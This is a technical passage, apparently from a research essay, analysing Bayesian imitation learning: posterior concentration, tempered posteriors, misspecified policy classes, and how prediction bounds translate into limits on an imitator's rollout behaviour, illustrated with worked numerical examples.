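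Haussler and Opper describe how to get a single-step guarantee when observations are independent. The learner averages all its predictions so far, including the one it made before seeing any data, instead of using only the latest. The expected divergence of this average is at most $R_n/n$, or 0.0043 nats in the example. The method doesn't carry over directly to a person whose actions depend on the past, because a prediction made for one situation may not suit the next.

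Memory alone doesn't change the growth rates. Bialek and colleagues find the same $\frac{K}{2} \ln n$ growth for processes that remember their entire past. Their result requires the total divergence between candidates to grow in proportion to $n$, and the process's randomness to do the same up to a bounded correction.

A demonstrator whose habits keep changing is harder to imitate. Suppose a demonstrator says yes with an unknown probability that jumps to an unrelated value about every 1,000 steps. An imitator could allow for this by assuming that, at each step, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the probability is redrawn from the prior. Allowing for the timing of each change adds about 8 nats to the bound, and learning the new value adds about 4 more. The bound then grows by about 12 nats per 1,000 steps for as long as the changes continue, even though the prior has candidates arbitrarily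 close to each value.

Sancetta studies a more flexible imitator, which can return to any of its earlier posteriors as well as to the prior. If the demonstrator goes back to an old habit, this imitator can reuse what it learned the first time.

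## Does the posterior concentrate near the demonstrator?

The posterior can put almost all its mass on policies far from the demonstrator even when the Bayes mixture predicts the demonstrator well. An imitator that averages all its candidates needs only enough prior mass near the demonstrator. An imitator that uses a single policy, either sampled at random from the posterior or chosen as the most probable candidate, also needs the posterior to concentrate there, because no other candidates offset that policy's errors.

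Suppose a demonstrator answers each request by flipping a fair coin. Half of the imitator's prior is on coins with a fixed yes-probability, uniform between 0 and 1. The other half is on scripts, which are infinite fixed lists of answers generated by fair coin flips. Averaged together, the scripts always give "yes" a probability of 1/2, so the mixture's regret is at most $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. Nearly fair coins also give the prior mass within every KL radius of the demonstrator. But after 1,000 requests with 500 yeses, 96% of the posterior is on scripts. Each remaining script matches all 1,000 answers and assigns probability 1 to its next answer, which is wrong for half of them.

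The extra log loss from drawing one policy instead of averaging is what van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, calls the mixability gap. At step $t$ it is

$$\delta_t = -\int \ln \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\, w(d\pi \mid h_{<t}) + \ln \xi(a_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

By Jensen's inequality, the gap is never negative. It is zero only if all policies with positive posterior probability assign the same probability to the observed action. The gap is infinite in the script example.

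The difference is harder to see when the imitator acts. Over a single rollout, drawing a policy from the posterior and following it produces each sequence of actions with the same probability as a mixture that keeps updating on its own actions. But an imitator that reuses one script gives the same answers in every rollout, which the demonstrator would not.

### Why prior mass isn't enough

The posterior mass of any set $A$ of policies is

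$$w(A \mid h_{<n+1}) = \frac{\int_A \frac{\pi(a_{1:n})}{\pi^d(a_{1:n})}\, w(d\pi)}{\xi(a_{1:n})/\pi^d(a_{1:n})}.$$

The denominator is $e$ to the power of minus the mixture's extra loss so far. Prior mass near the demonstrator limits that loss, which keeps the denominator from getting too small, but it doesn't limit the numerator. If $A$ contains the policies far from the demonstrator, each one's likelihood ratio usually shrinks exponentially with $n$. But its average over the demonstrator's histories can stay at 1, because the ratio is very large on a few rare histories. For example, if the demonstrator flips a fair coin at each step, a policy that follows a fixed script matches all $n$ flips with probability $2^{-n}$, and its ratio is then $2^n$. With enough far policies, some always have a large ratio by chance.

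Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior concentrates at the truth with probability 1 if the truth is drawn from the prior. This doesn't guarantee that it concentrates near a particular human demonstrator. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, point out that a prior with all its mass on a single distribution satisfies Doob's theorem, but its posterior fails to concentrate at the truth if the truth is any other distribution.

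Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem applies to a particular true distribution. If the observations are independent draws from that distribution, and the prior puts positive mass within every KL radius of it, then the posterior mass of each of its weak neighborhoods goes to 1. A weak neighborhood contains the distributions that give nearly the right averages for some fixed, finite list of smooth quantities.

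With finitely many actions, being weakly close to the demonstrator means assigning nearly the right probability to every action, so the posterior concentrates in the ordinary sense. With continuous actions, it means much less. A distribution that allows only every other thousandth of a degree of steering angle can be weakly close to one that allows them all. The script example falls outside the theorem because a script's answers aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution.

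### Three conditions for concentration

Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, prove a stronger result for independent observations, using Hellinger distance. Their squared radius corresponds to the KL radius $\varepsilon$ used here. As $n$ grows, $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that $n\varepsilon$ goes to infinity. $C$ is a positive constant, and $S$ is a set of policies that can grow with $n$.

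| Condition | Requirement | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mass near the demonstrator | $w(B) \ge e^{-Cn\varepsilon}$ | Keeps the denominator from getting too small |
| Limited size | $S$ has at most $e^{n\varepsilon}$ policies that are all at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart | Allows a statistical test to tell the demonstrator from every far policy in $S$ |
| Little mass outside | Policies outside $S$ have prior mass at most $e^{-(C+4)n\varepsilon}$ | Makes their part of the numerator negligible |

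Under these conditions, for a large enough constant $M$, the posterior mass on policies whose squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator exceeds $M^2\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

Here $B$ is the KL neighborhood of radius $\varepsilon$ with the requirement, mentioned earlier, that the average of $X^2$ is also at most $\varepsilon$. The prior-mass condition alone gives a regret of at most $(1+C)\,n\varepsilon$, and the other two conditions are needed only for concentration.

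The size condition limits the total error of a set of hypothesis tests. For each small cluster of policies far from the demonstrator, there is a test that distinguishes the demonstrator from every policy in the cluster, with an error probability that falls exponentially with $n$ times the squared distance. These errors add up over clusters, but the total is small if there are only about $e^{n\varepsilon}$ clusters and each is several times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the demonstrator.

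There may be too many policies outside $S$ for any test to work. But each policy's likelihood ratio averages at most 1, so together these policies add no more to the numerator, on average, than their prior mass. The extra 4 in the exponent leaves a margin between that mass and the smallest likely denominator.

A prior that spreads its mass evenly over $e^{n\varepsilon}$ clusters gives each cluster a mass of about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so it can meet the mass and size conditions at the same radius. In the earlier example with a million parameters and a billion steps, both conditions give a radius of about 0.0029, ignoring constants.

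Once the posterior has concentrated, Ghosal and colleagues choose a single policy by drawing a ball around each policy, with the radius at which the posterior concentrates, and picking the policy whose ball holds the most posterior mass. The demonstrator's ball holds nearly all the mass, and the chosen policy's ball holds at least as much, so the two must overlap. The chosen policy is therefore within twice the radius of the demonstrator. Choosing the single most probable policy doesn't guarantee this.

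### A posterior that fails

Barron and colleagues give an example in which the prior has mass within every KL radius of the demonstrator, but the posterior still fails to concentrate near it. The demonstrator picks a number uniformly between 0 and 1 at every step. Half of the prior is on smooth candidates with a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, whose KL divergence from the demonstrator is $\theta$. Their prior density is proportional to $e^{-1/\theta}$, so every radius contains some of their prior mass.

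The other half of the prior is on candidates that can memorize the data. For each whole number $N$, divide the interval into $2N^2$ equal cells. A level-$N$ memorizer has density 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the rest. Level $N$ gets a share of the prior proportional to $1/N^2$, split equally among its memorizers. Every memorizer has infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator and a squared Hellinger distance of 0.59 from it.

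After 1,000 draws, nearly every draw has its own cell at high levels, and a memorizer is ruled out unless all of those cells have density 2. About one memorizer in $2^{1000}$ meets this condition, but each one that does has $2^{1000}$ times the demonstrator's likelihood. The two factors nearly cancel, and the memorizers contribute at least 0.0005 to the mixture's likelihood ratio. In at least half of all runs, the smooth candidates contribute less than $2 \times 10^{-27}$, so they have less than $10^{-23}$ of the posterior. Barron and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the memorizers' posterior mass comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

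The mixture still predicts very well. A likelihood ratio of 0.0005 means an extra loss of at most about 7.5 nats over the 1,000 draws, whereas the neighborhood bound, which counts only the smooth candidates, is 69 nats. The surviving memorizers differ on the unvisited cells, and their average is almost flat. But a single memorizer assigns zero probability to half the interval, so an imitator that predicts with only one has about an even chance of infinite log loss on the next draw.

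The posterior gathers in weak neighborhoods of the demonstrator, as Schwartz's theorem requires, because a high-level memorizer assigns about the right probability to any wide interval. The other two conditions can't both hold. Level $N$ has roughly $2^{2N^2}$ memorizers, so including the high levels makes the set $S$ far too large for the size condition, but $S$ can't leave them out because the prior mass above level $N$ falls only like $1/N$.

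Even a large prior weight on the exact demonstrator doesn't guarantee that the posterior concentrates near it after a given number of observations. In a finite example by Zhang, the demonstrator chooses uniformly from an enormous set of options and has a prior weight of 1/4. For 20 observations, there are $2^{20}$ rivals, or about a million, that share the remaining 3/4 equally. Each rival assigns twice the demonstrator's probability to a random half of the options and zero to the rest. On average, one rival is consistent with all 20 observations, and any such rival has three times the demonstrator's posterior weight. The most probable candidate is therefore a rival in about 63% of cases, although the mixture's regret is at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats.

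Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, report that Barron's example is the only known case of its kind, and show that its posterior concentrates correctly for every truth in the class except the uniform distribution. They prove that, in a broad class of models, such a failure requires a prior built with precise knowledge of the truth. The script example also depends on a precise match between the prior and the truth. If the demonstrator says yes 70% of the time instead of 50%, the scripts lose about 0.08 nats per request to the best coin, and after 1,000 requests their posterior share is typically around $10^{-34}$.

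That is reassuring for independent draws from one distribution, the setting of Bariletto and Walker's theorems. But a human's actions depend on a history that never repeats, and a rich class of policies contains many more policies that memorize such a record.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The memorizers win because their advantage in likelihood exactly makes up for their rarity. A small change to Bayes' rule breaks this balance. Choose a power $\gamma$ below 1 and set

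$$w_\gamma(\pi \mid h_{<n+1}) \propto w(\pi)\, \pi(a_{1:n})^\gamma.$$

This is a tempered posterior, which gives each observation less influence. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and 1,000 draws, a surviving memorizer's advantage falls from $2^{1000}$ to $2^{500}$. Still only about one memorizer in $2^{1000}$ survives, so the smooth candidates now hold almost all of the posterior.

Zhang proves that prior mass near the truth is enough for tempered posteriors, without any condition on the size of the class. For independent observations and $\gamma = 1/2$, the theorem implies that

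$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int H^2(\pi^d, \pi)\; w_{1/2}(d\pi \mid h_{<n+1})\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon - \frac{2}{n}\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$$

for every radius $\varepsilon$. The right-hand side is at most twice the neighborhood bound on regret per step. In Barron's example it is about 0.10 after 1,000 draws at the best radius, well below the memorizers' 0.59.

The bound becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where the counterexamples apply. The proof of the regret bound also doesn't cover tempered predictions, because their product is no longer one average over whole sequences. Van Ommen recommends the ordinary posterior when only log loss matters.

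### When the demonstrator is outside the class

If no candidate policy matches the demonstrator, the posterior can at best concentrate near the closest one, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the demonstrator. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that it does so for independent observations. Their result requires enough prior mass on policies whose divergence exceeds this minimum by at most $\varepsilon$.

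The size condition becomes harder to meet. The tests must now separate the truth from averages of far candidates as well as from the candidates themselves, since an average may fit the data better than any candidate in it. In the earlier example where a fresh coin flip decides which of two colleagues answers each request, the average of the two candidates matches the demonstrator exactly. Neither candidate is closer to the demonstrator than the other, yet in about half of all runs of 10,000 requests, one of them ends with a posterior weight below $10^{-64}$.

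Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, drops the assumption of independence, which matters for human demonstrators. Let $h(\pi)$ be a candidate's long-run KL divergence per step from the demonstrator, and $h_{\min}$ the smallest value in the class (ignoring sets with no prior mass). Under the paper's assumptions, a candidate's posterior density shrinks roughly like

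$$e^{-n\,(h(\pi) - h_{\min})}.$$

A candidate that is 0.001 nats per word worse than the best therefore loses a factor of $e$ every 1,000 words.

Shalizi's main example is a random sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. Predicting the next digit can require looking arbitrarily far back, but each candidate is a Markov chain with a fixed, finite memory. Every candidate is therefore wrong, but chains with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the true process, and the posterior moves toward them as data accumulate.

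The theorem requires each candidate's average log loss relative to the demonstrator's to converge over time, which may not hold for a person whose habits keep changing. It also requires the prior to give exponentially little mass to candidates for which this convergence is too slow. Shalizi warns about one kind of slow candidate, which predicts that the record so far will repeat endlessly, so it fits every past action perfectly but can fail on the next. Both conditions depend on the demonstrator as well as the prior, so nobody can check them from the prior alone.

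### Good predictions from a bad posterior

When the class is wrong, the mixture can predict better than the best candidate while its posterior concentrates on poor ones. Van Ommen studies this, building on research by Peter Grünwald and John Langford. In one of the experiments, the mixture's squared error was about three times the best candidate's until around 100 observations. This seems paradoxical because the mixture's total log loss is guaranteed to be close to the best candidate's or lower, and any single candidate with nearly the best log loss must also have nearly the best squared error.

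The candidates in that experiment are curves with the same amount of random noise everywhere. Half of the data points are identical and noise-free, and the rest are noisy. The posterior spreads over complicated curves that all pass through the noise-free point but are badly wrong elsewhere. Their mixture is very confident at the noise-free point, and its gains there outweigh its losses at the other points. After about 90 observations, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single candidate. If the data had come from a candidate drawn from the prior, a lead that large would have had a probability below $e^{-30}$.

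So the guarantee on log loss holds, but the mixture doesn't resemble any of its members, and the link between log loss and squared error holds only for single candidates. This can't happen if the class already contains every average of its members. In the regression experiment, the posterior recovered after about 100 observations. Grünwald and Langford found a classification problem in which the posterior never recovers and keeps moving from one bad candidate to another.

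Grünwald's remedy, SafeBayes, uses a tempered posterior with a power chosen from the data. It scores each power by the log loss of policies drawn from the posterior, instead of the log loss of their mixture. A drawn policy can't benefit from averaging, so a low score means the posterior's mass is on candidates that predict well individually.

### Why the top-models method doesn't carry over

The guarantees for Cohen and colleagues' query-asking imitator depend on the demonstrator staying among its leading candidates. A short argument shows why an exact match does stay. Each new action $a$ multiplies the inverse of the demonstrator's posterior weight by $\xi(a)/\pi^d(a)$, leaving the history out of the notation. When the demonstrator chooses the action, the average of this factor is

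$$\sum_a \pi^d(a)\, \frac{\xi(a)}{\pi^d(a)} = \sum_a \xi(a) = 1.$$

The inverse weight is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. If there are actions the demonstrator never takes, the sum leaves them out and is at most 1, so the inverse weight may fall on average but cannot rise. In Zhang's example with 20 observations, the inverse weight is $1 + 3k$ when $k$ rivals survive. On average one rival survives, so the inverse weight averages 4, its starting value.

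By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at $1/w(\pi^d)$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha/w(\pi^d)$. A candidate with a posterior weight above $\alpha$ always counts as leading, so the earlier guarantee follows. With the travel agent's 531,441 policies and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the chance that the demonstrator ever stops counting as leading is at most about 5 in a billion.

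Now replace the demonstrator with a merely close policy $\hat\pi$. The factor becomes $\xi(a)/\hat\pi(a)$, but the demonstrator still chooses the actions, so the average is

$$\sum_a \pi^d(a)\, \frac{\xi(a)}{\hat\pi(a)},$$

which can exceed 1. Once the mixture has learned to match the demonstrator, it equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of $\hat\pi$ from the demonstrator. For the earlier candidate that says yes 52% of the time instead of 50%, this compounds to a factor of about 9 million over 10,000 steps.

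The expected logarithm of the posterior weight shows the same drift:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln w(\hat\pi \mid h_{<n+1})\big] = \ln w(\hat\pi) + R_n - D_n(\hat\pi).$$

If the class contains closer policies, $R_n$ eventually grows more slowly than $D_n(\hat\pi)$, and the weight of $\hat\pi$ falls below any fixed $\alpha$.

Even the candidate closest to the demonstrator can lose almost all its posterior weight. With the two colleagues and a fresh coin flip for each request, one colleague's weight drops below $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ as soon as the yeses and noes differ by 15, which takes 225 requests on average. If the prior covers a continuum, no single policy has any posterior weight, so there are no leading candidates to consult.

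A stricter kind of closeness gives a guarantee that lasts for a limited time. Suppose the log ratio between the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$ on any step. The inverse weight then grows on average by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$ per step, and the probability that the weight of $\hat\pi$ falls below $\alpha$ within $n$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{w(\hat\pi)}\, e^{n\varepsilon}.$$

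With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha$ a trillionth of $w(\hat\pi)$, this stays below 1% for about 23,000 steps, or a day and a half of speech at 16,000 words a day. Covering a year would require $\alpha$ to be about $e^{-5800}$ times $w(\hat\pi)$. The bound on queries grows as $\alpha^{-3}$, so it would be far larger than the 5.8 million words the person speaks in that year.

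## What does the bound guarantee when the imitator acts alone?

The bound limits how often the imitator does something the demonstrator would never do. This limit covers the whole rollout and weakens as the rollout gets longer, because a mismatch of $\varepsilon$ nats per step adds up to $H\varepsilon$ nats over $H$ steps. Even if an imitator predicts very well, the bound can therefore guarantee almost nothing when it acts alone for a long time.

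### From predictions to rollouts

Suppose the demonstrator completes $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and every episode starts afresh, like a request from a new client. Let $P^d$ be the probability distribution over episodes when the demonstrator acts. Let $P^{(i)}$ be the distribution when the imitator acts instead, after watching the first $i-1$ episodes. The imitator keeps updating its posterior while it acts, and treats each of its own actions as if the demonstrator had taken it.

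The environment's probabilities cancel as before. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two distributions is then the imitator's expected extra log loss on episode $i$:

$$D_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^d \,\big\|\, P^{(i)}\big)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the earlier episodes. The $N$ episodes contain $NH$ observed steps, so the neighborhood bound gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i = R_{NH} \;\le\; NH\varepsilon - \ln w(B_\varepsilon).$$

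Dividing by $N$ gives the average divergence per rollout:

$$\bar{D} \;\le\; \frac{-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)}{N} + H\varepsilon.$$

This is an average over all stages of training, so it doesn't guarantee that the final imitator is good. But an imitator meets the bound if, before each rollout, it picks one of the $N$ stages at random and follows that stage's predictions to the end. Its rollouts then follow the average of the distributions $P^{(i)}$, and KL divergence is convex, so the expected divergence is at most $\bar{D}$. This is Haussler and Opper's averaging method from earlier. It needs independent observations, so we apply it to whole episodes, which can be independent even though the steps within them depend on one another.

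The guarantee assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever takes it, and that the imitator's rollouts start the way the demonstrator's episodes did. It also assumes that all the training episodes came from the demonstrator. If someone adds the imitator's own rollouts to the training data, the bound no longer covers what the imitator does next.

### Why the bound has no H-squared term

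Older analyses of imitation contain a factor of $H^2$. If an imitator makes a mistake on one step in 100,000 when it faces the demonstrator's histories, about 1% of its 1,000-step rollouts will contain a mistake. If it never recovers, the first mistake spoils about 500 steps on average, so the expected number of bad steps is about 5 per rollout. Rollouts ten times as long would have about a hundred times as many bad steps.

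The divergence limits the probability that a rollout goes wrong at all, which grows only in proportion to $H$. Each term in the chain rule averages over histories that the demonstrator produced, so the sum includes the first departure from the demonstrator's behavior but nothing after it. The bound avoids a factor of $H^2$ only by covering how often rollouts go wrong and not how badly.

Foster and colleagues make the argument exact for a deterministic demonstrator. In one case, the demonstrator acts, and we sample the imitator's choice at every step. In the other, the imitator acts, and we compare its actions with the demonstrator's choices. The probability of at least one disagreement is the same in both cases, because the two histories are identical until the first disagreement. An error rate measured on the demonstrator's histories therefore also applies to the imitator's rollouts, as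 long as it is the fraction of rollouts with at least one disagreement, rather than the fraction of steps.

The older analyses have another factor of $H$ because they bound the average error per step, by about $\ln|\Pi|/N$ for a class of $|\Pi|$ policies, and then multiply by $H$ to cover a rollout. The exact-weight bound limits the total divergence over all $NH$ steps, so with equal prior weights the average divergence per rollout is at most $\ln|\Pi|/N$.

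### From divergence to the probability of an event

Let $E$ be any event in a rollout that the demonstrator never causes, and let $p$ be its probability when the imitator acts. Sorting rollouts into those with $E$ and those without it discards information, which can't increase the divergence. The demonstrator's rollouts all fall in the group without $E$, to which the imitator gives a probability of $1-p$. So

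$$D \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(0 \,\|\, p) = -\ln(1-p), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p \;\le\; 1 - e^{-D}.$$

The same argument applies to events that the demonstrator sometimes causes. If the demonstrator causes an event with probability $p_0$, the imitator's probability $p$ must satisfy $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) \le D$. The last column of the table shows how many words it takes for a mismatch of 0.001 nats per word to add up to each divergence, leaving out the term for the neighborhood's prior mass.

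| Divergence $D$ | Event the demonstrator never causes | Event in 1% of the demonstrator's rollouts | Event in half of them | Words at 0.001 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | At most 1.0% | At most 3.1% | At most 57% | 10 |
| 1 | At most 63% | At most 65% | At most 96.5% | 1,000 |
| 20 | At most 99.9999998% | Over 99.9999% allowed | Over 99.9999% allowed | 20,000 |

At a divergence of 20 nats, the bound allows almost any behavior. At 0.001 nats per word, the divergence would reach 20 nats after 20,000 words, which a person speaks in about a day and a quarter.

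The divergence alone cannot give a tighter limit on $p$. The policy described earlier, which copies the demonstrator but strays with probability $\delta$ at each step, has a divergence of $D=-H\ln(1-\delta)$ over a rollout. It strays at least once with probability $1-(1-\delta)^H$, which equals $1-e^{-D}$.

The limit also applies to each rollout separately. If it is 2%, a million rollouts could include 20,000 in which the imitator does something the demonstrator never would, and all of these could be harmful.

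### How small the radius must be

Suppose the neighborhood's prior mass costs $10^7$ nats, the demonstrator provides $10^9$ episodes, and each rollout lasts 1,000 steps. Finding the neighborhood then adds only 0.01 nats per rollout, and the rest depends on the radius:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ (nats per step) | Mismatch per rollout, $H\varepsilon$ | Bound on $\bar{D}$ | Limit for an event the demonstrator never causes |
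|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1 | 1.01 | 64% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.1% |

A limit of about 2% needs a radius near $10^{-5}$ nats per step, a hundred times smaller than the radius of 0.001 used in earlier examples. More episodes can't make up for a larger radius. With a hundred times as many, the first row's limit would still be 63%. (The table holds the prior cost at $10^7$ nats throughout, although in practice a smaller neighborhood has less mass and costs more to find.)

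The amount of data is also a problem. If each step is a word, $10^9$ episodes contain $10^{12}$ words, or more than 2,000 lifetimes of speech. The demonstrator would have to be a large group of people, and the imitator would learn to behave like a random member of that group.

One person's lifetime supplies about 470,000 episodes of 1,000 words. Finding the 8-megabyte program from earlier, which might stay within 0.001 nats per word of a person's speech, adds 44 million nats to the bound on total error. Averaged over the episodes, the bound is about 95 nats per episode, which allows nearly anything. Even for ten-word replies, the bound on $\bar{D}$ is about 0.96 nats, which corresponds to an event limit of 62%. The program could be only about 850 bytes long if finding the neighborhood were to add just 0.01 nats per 1,000-word episode. The imitator's predictions are probably much better late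 in training than on average, but the bound doesn't show this.

The best radius depends on the rollout length. The number of observed steps is now $NH$, so longer episodes also provide more data, and a prior with mass arbitrarily close to the demonstrator can use a smaller radius. Putting $n = NH$ into the earlier formulas gives these bounds for $10^9$ episodes:

| Prior mass near the demonstrator | Bound on $\bar{D}$ | $H = 1{,}000$ | $H = 100{,}000$ |
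|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon^\lambda$, with $\lambda = 500{,}000$ | $\frac{\lambda}{N}\left(\ln\frac{NH}{\lambda} + 1\right)$ | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ | $2\sqrt{H/N}$ | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Zero below $\varepsilon_0 = 10^{-5}$ | At least $H\varepsilon_0$ | At least 0.01 | At least 1 |

Rollout length barely matters in a regular model with a million parameters, but matters a lot if every candidate stays some distance from the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues' bound for learners that choose one policy shows a similar division. It grows at most logarithmically with $H$ when the number of parameters is fixed, but can grow like a power of $H$ for richer classes.

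### Behavior cloning with log loss

Foster and colleagues study behavior cloning, which chooses the single policy that gives the demonstrator's recorded actions the highest probability. If the class is finite and contains the demonstrator, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen policy's rollouts are within a squared Hellinger distance of

$$\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

of the demonstrator's. This has nearly the same form as the Bayes mixture's $\ln|\Pi|/N$ for equal prior weights, and neither expression contains $H$.

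They then convert the distance into lost reward. Suppose the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and $R$. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of $R$, however long the episodes are. If each step can earn one unit of reward, then $R = H$ and the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to $H$, rather than $H^2$ as in the older analysis. Linear growth is provably the best possible in general, even for a learner that can ask the demonstrator what to do in situations it has reached by itself.

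The number of candidates must not grow quickly with $H$, though. If each step has its own policy, $\ln|\Pi|$ is proportional to $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$. Language models avoid this because they use the same weights at every position.

When the demonstrator acts randomly, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $1/N$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. This is because a divergence of 0.01 lets the probability of an event change by only 1 percentage point if the event never happens under the demonstrator, but by 7 points if it happens half the time (see the table of event probabilities).

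The experiments trained each imitator on the actions of a neural network and varied the length of the task. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average didn't depend on the length. Between 50 and 500 steps, the imitator's shortfall in Walker2d stayed about the same, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because they contain more data.

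Imitation did get worse with length on two other tasks. The effect was slight when the task was steering a car around obstacles. In the other task, a small language model imitated another of the same design at closing a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the decline to the demonstrator, which needs a more complex policy for longer strings. The size of the demonstrator's weights, a rough measure of complexity, grew with length in both tasks, and much more for the brackets.

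These results support the theory under its own assumptions. Each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so an exact match was always available, which isn't true for a human demonstrator. Continuous actions can also break the guarantee. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), earlier work by Simchowitz and colleagues showed that log loss isn't enough to imitate a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions in a deterministic environment.

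Noise in the demonstrations also limits the guarantee. Matching a clean expert from noisy recordings is a harder problem. For it, Sriraman and colleagues multiply the squared Hellinger distance by a factor that exceeds 40,000 over 1,000 steps if noise replaces 1% of the expert's actions.

### When the demonstrator is outside the class

If no candidate matches the demonstrator, minimizing log loss can select a policy whose rollouts go wrong far more often than another candidate's would. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a two-candidate example, which we can adapt to a support agent who writes 1,000-word replies, always in the client's language. One request in 100,000 is in Welsh, 4.6% are in French and the rest are in English.

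- Candidate A is perfect in English and French, but gives each word of the agent's Welsh replies only a hundredth of the right probability.
- Candidate B is perfect in English and Welsh, but opens one French reply in five with the wrong word.

A fails in 0.001% of rollouts and B in 0.92%, so A is the better imitator by a factor of about 900. But each Welsh reply adds $1{,}000 \times \ln 100 = 4{,}605$ nats to A's log loss, while each French reply adds only $\ln 1.25 = 0.22$ to B's. Over all requests, B has the lower average log loss, at 0.010 nats per reply against 0.046 for A.

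A Bayes mixture of the two also ends up relying on B. It relies on A until the first Welsh request, because A fits the French replies better. After 100,000 requests A is typically about 1,000 nats ahead, but a single Welsh reply puts B ahead.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure error as the squared Hellinger distance between whole rollouts, written $\Delta$ here because $H$ now stands for the rollout length. They show that, in general, minimizing log loss can give an error about $H \ln W$ times the best achievable, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and a candidate's. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives an example where the best available policy has an error of order $1/H$, but the policy that minimizes log loss has an error that doesn't shrink as $H$ grows, even with infinite data and perfect optimization.

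The neighborhood bound already contains this factor, inside $H\varepsilon$. Over a whole rollout the probability ratio can reach $W^H$, and an inequality that Rohatgi and colleagues quote then gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; (2 + H\ln W)\,\Delta.$$

So if some candidate $\hat\pi$ has a rollout error of $\Delta$, the neighborhood bound becomes

$$\bar{D} \;\le\; \frac{-\ln w(\hat\pi)}{N} + (2 + H\ln W)\,\Delta.$$

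The bound holds for the support agent and is fairly tight. B's divergence of 0.010 nats per rollout gives an event limit of 1.0%, close to its actual failure rate of 0.92%. The bound doesn't guarantee that the imitator will be nearly as good as the best candidate. A small radius in KL divergence rules out this kind of failure, but a candidate that almost always acts correctly may still be far outside it.

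### Why the amplification is hard to avoid

The factor of $H$ is avoidable in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues use a method from statistics called the ρ-estimator, which compares candidates in pairs on whole episodes. If $x$ is the ratio of a candidate's probability for an episode to its rival's, the candidate's score is

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x} - 1}{\sqrt{1/x} + 1},$$

and lower is better. The method adds up the scores and chooses the candidate whose toughest rival makes it look least bad. The score always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so one terrible episode can't outweigh thousands of good ones. For the support agent, Welsh requests add 0.00001 to A's average score and French requests subtract about 0.0026, so A wins. The chosen policy's error is at most a constant times the best available, whatever the length, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

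But the method has to compare every candidate with every rival, which is impractical for a large class. Training a model one step at a time doesn't help either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any such method can incur a factor of order $H$, even with unlimited data, although the smallest achievable error in their example is only $2^{-H}$.

They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm for a simplified language model with fixed features can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of $H$. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* points out that the proof doesn't rule out a fixed power such as $\sqrt{H}$. When there are only two possible actions, Rohatgi and colleagues can divide the factor by any chosen constant in polynomial time, but the time needed grows steeply with the constant.

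Access to the demonstrator's probabilities would make the problem statistically easier. The learner could average each candidate's probability for an episode with the demonstrator's, which would cap the log loss at $\ln 2$ above the demonstrator's. A human can't report the probability of every word, but this could work when one network learns from another. Even then, the optimization may be hard.

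### Why chi-squared closeness helps

Foster and colleagues do have a guarantee for demonstrators outside the class that contains no explicit factor of $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance between the rollouts of the chosen policy and the demonstrator is at most

$$\frac{6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + 2\min_{\pi\in\Pi} \ln\big(1 + \chi^2(P^d \,\|\, P^\pi)\big).$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, so it is enormous for any candidate that gives the demonstrator's rollouts very little probability. It is about $10^{1995}$ for candidate A, because of the Welsh replies, and 0.012 for B. A candidate with a small chi-squared divergence can't have the rare, huge losses that make log loss misleading, so a long rollout has no such losses to amplify.

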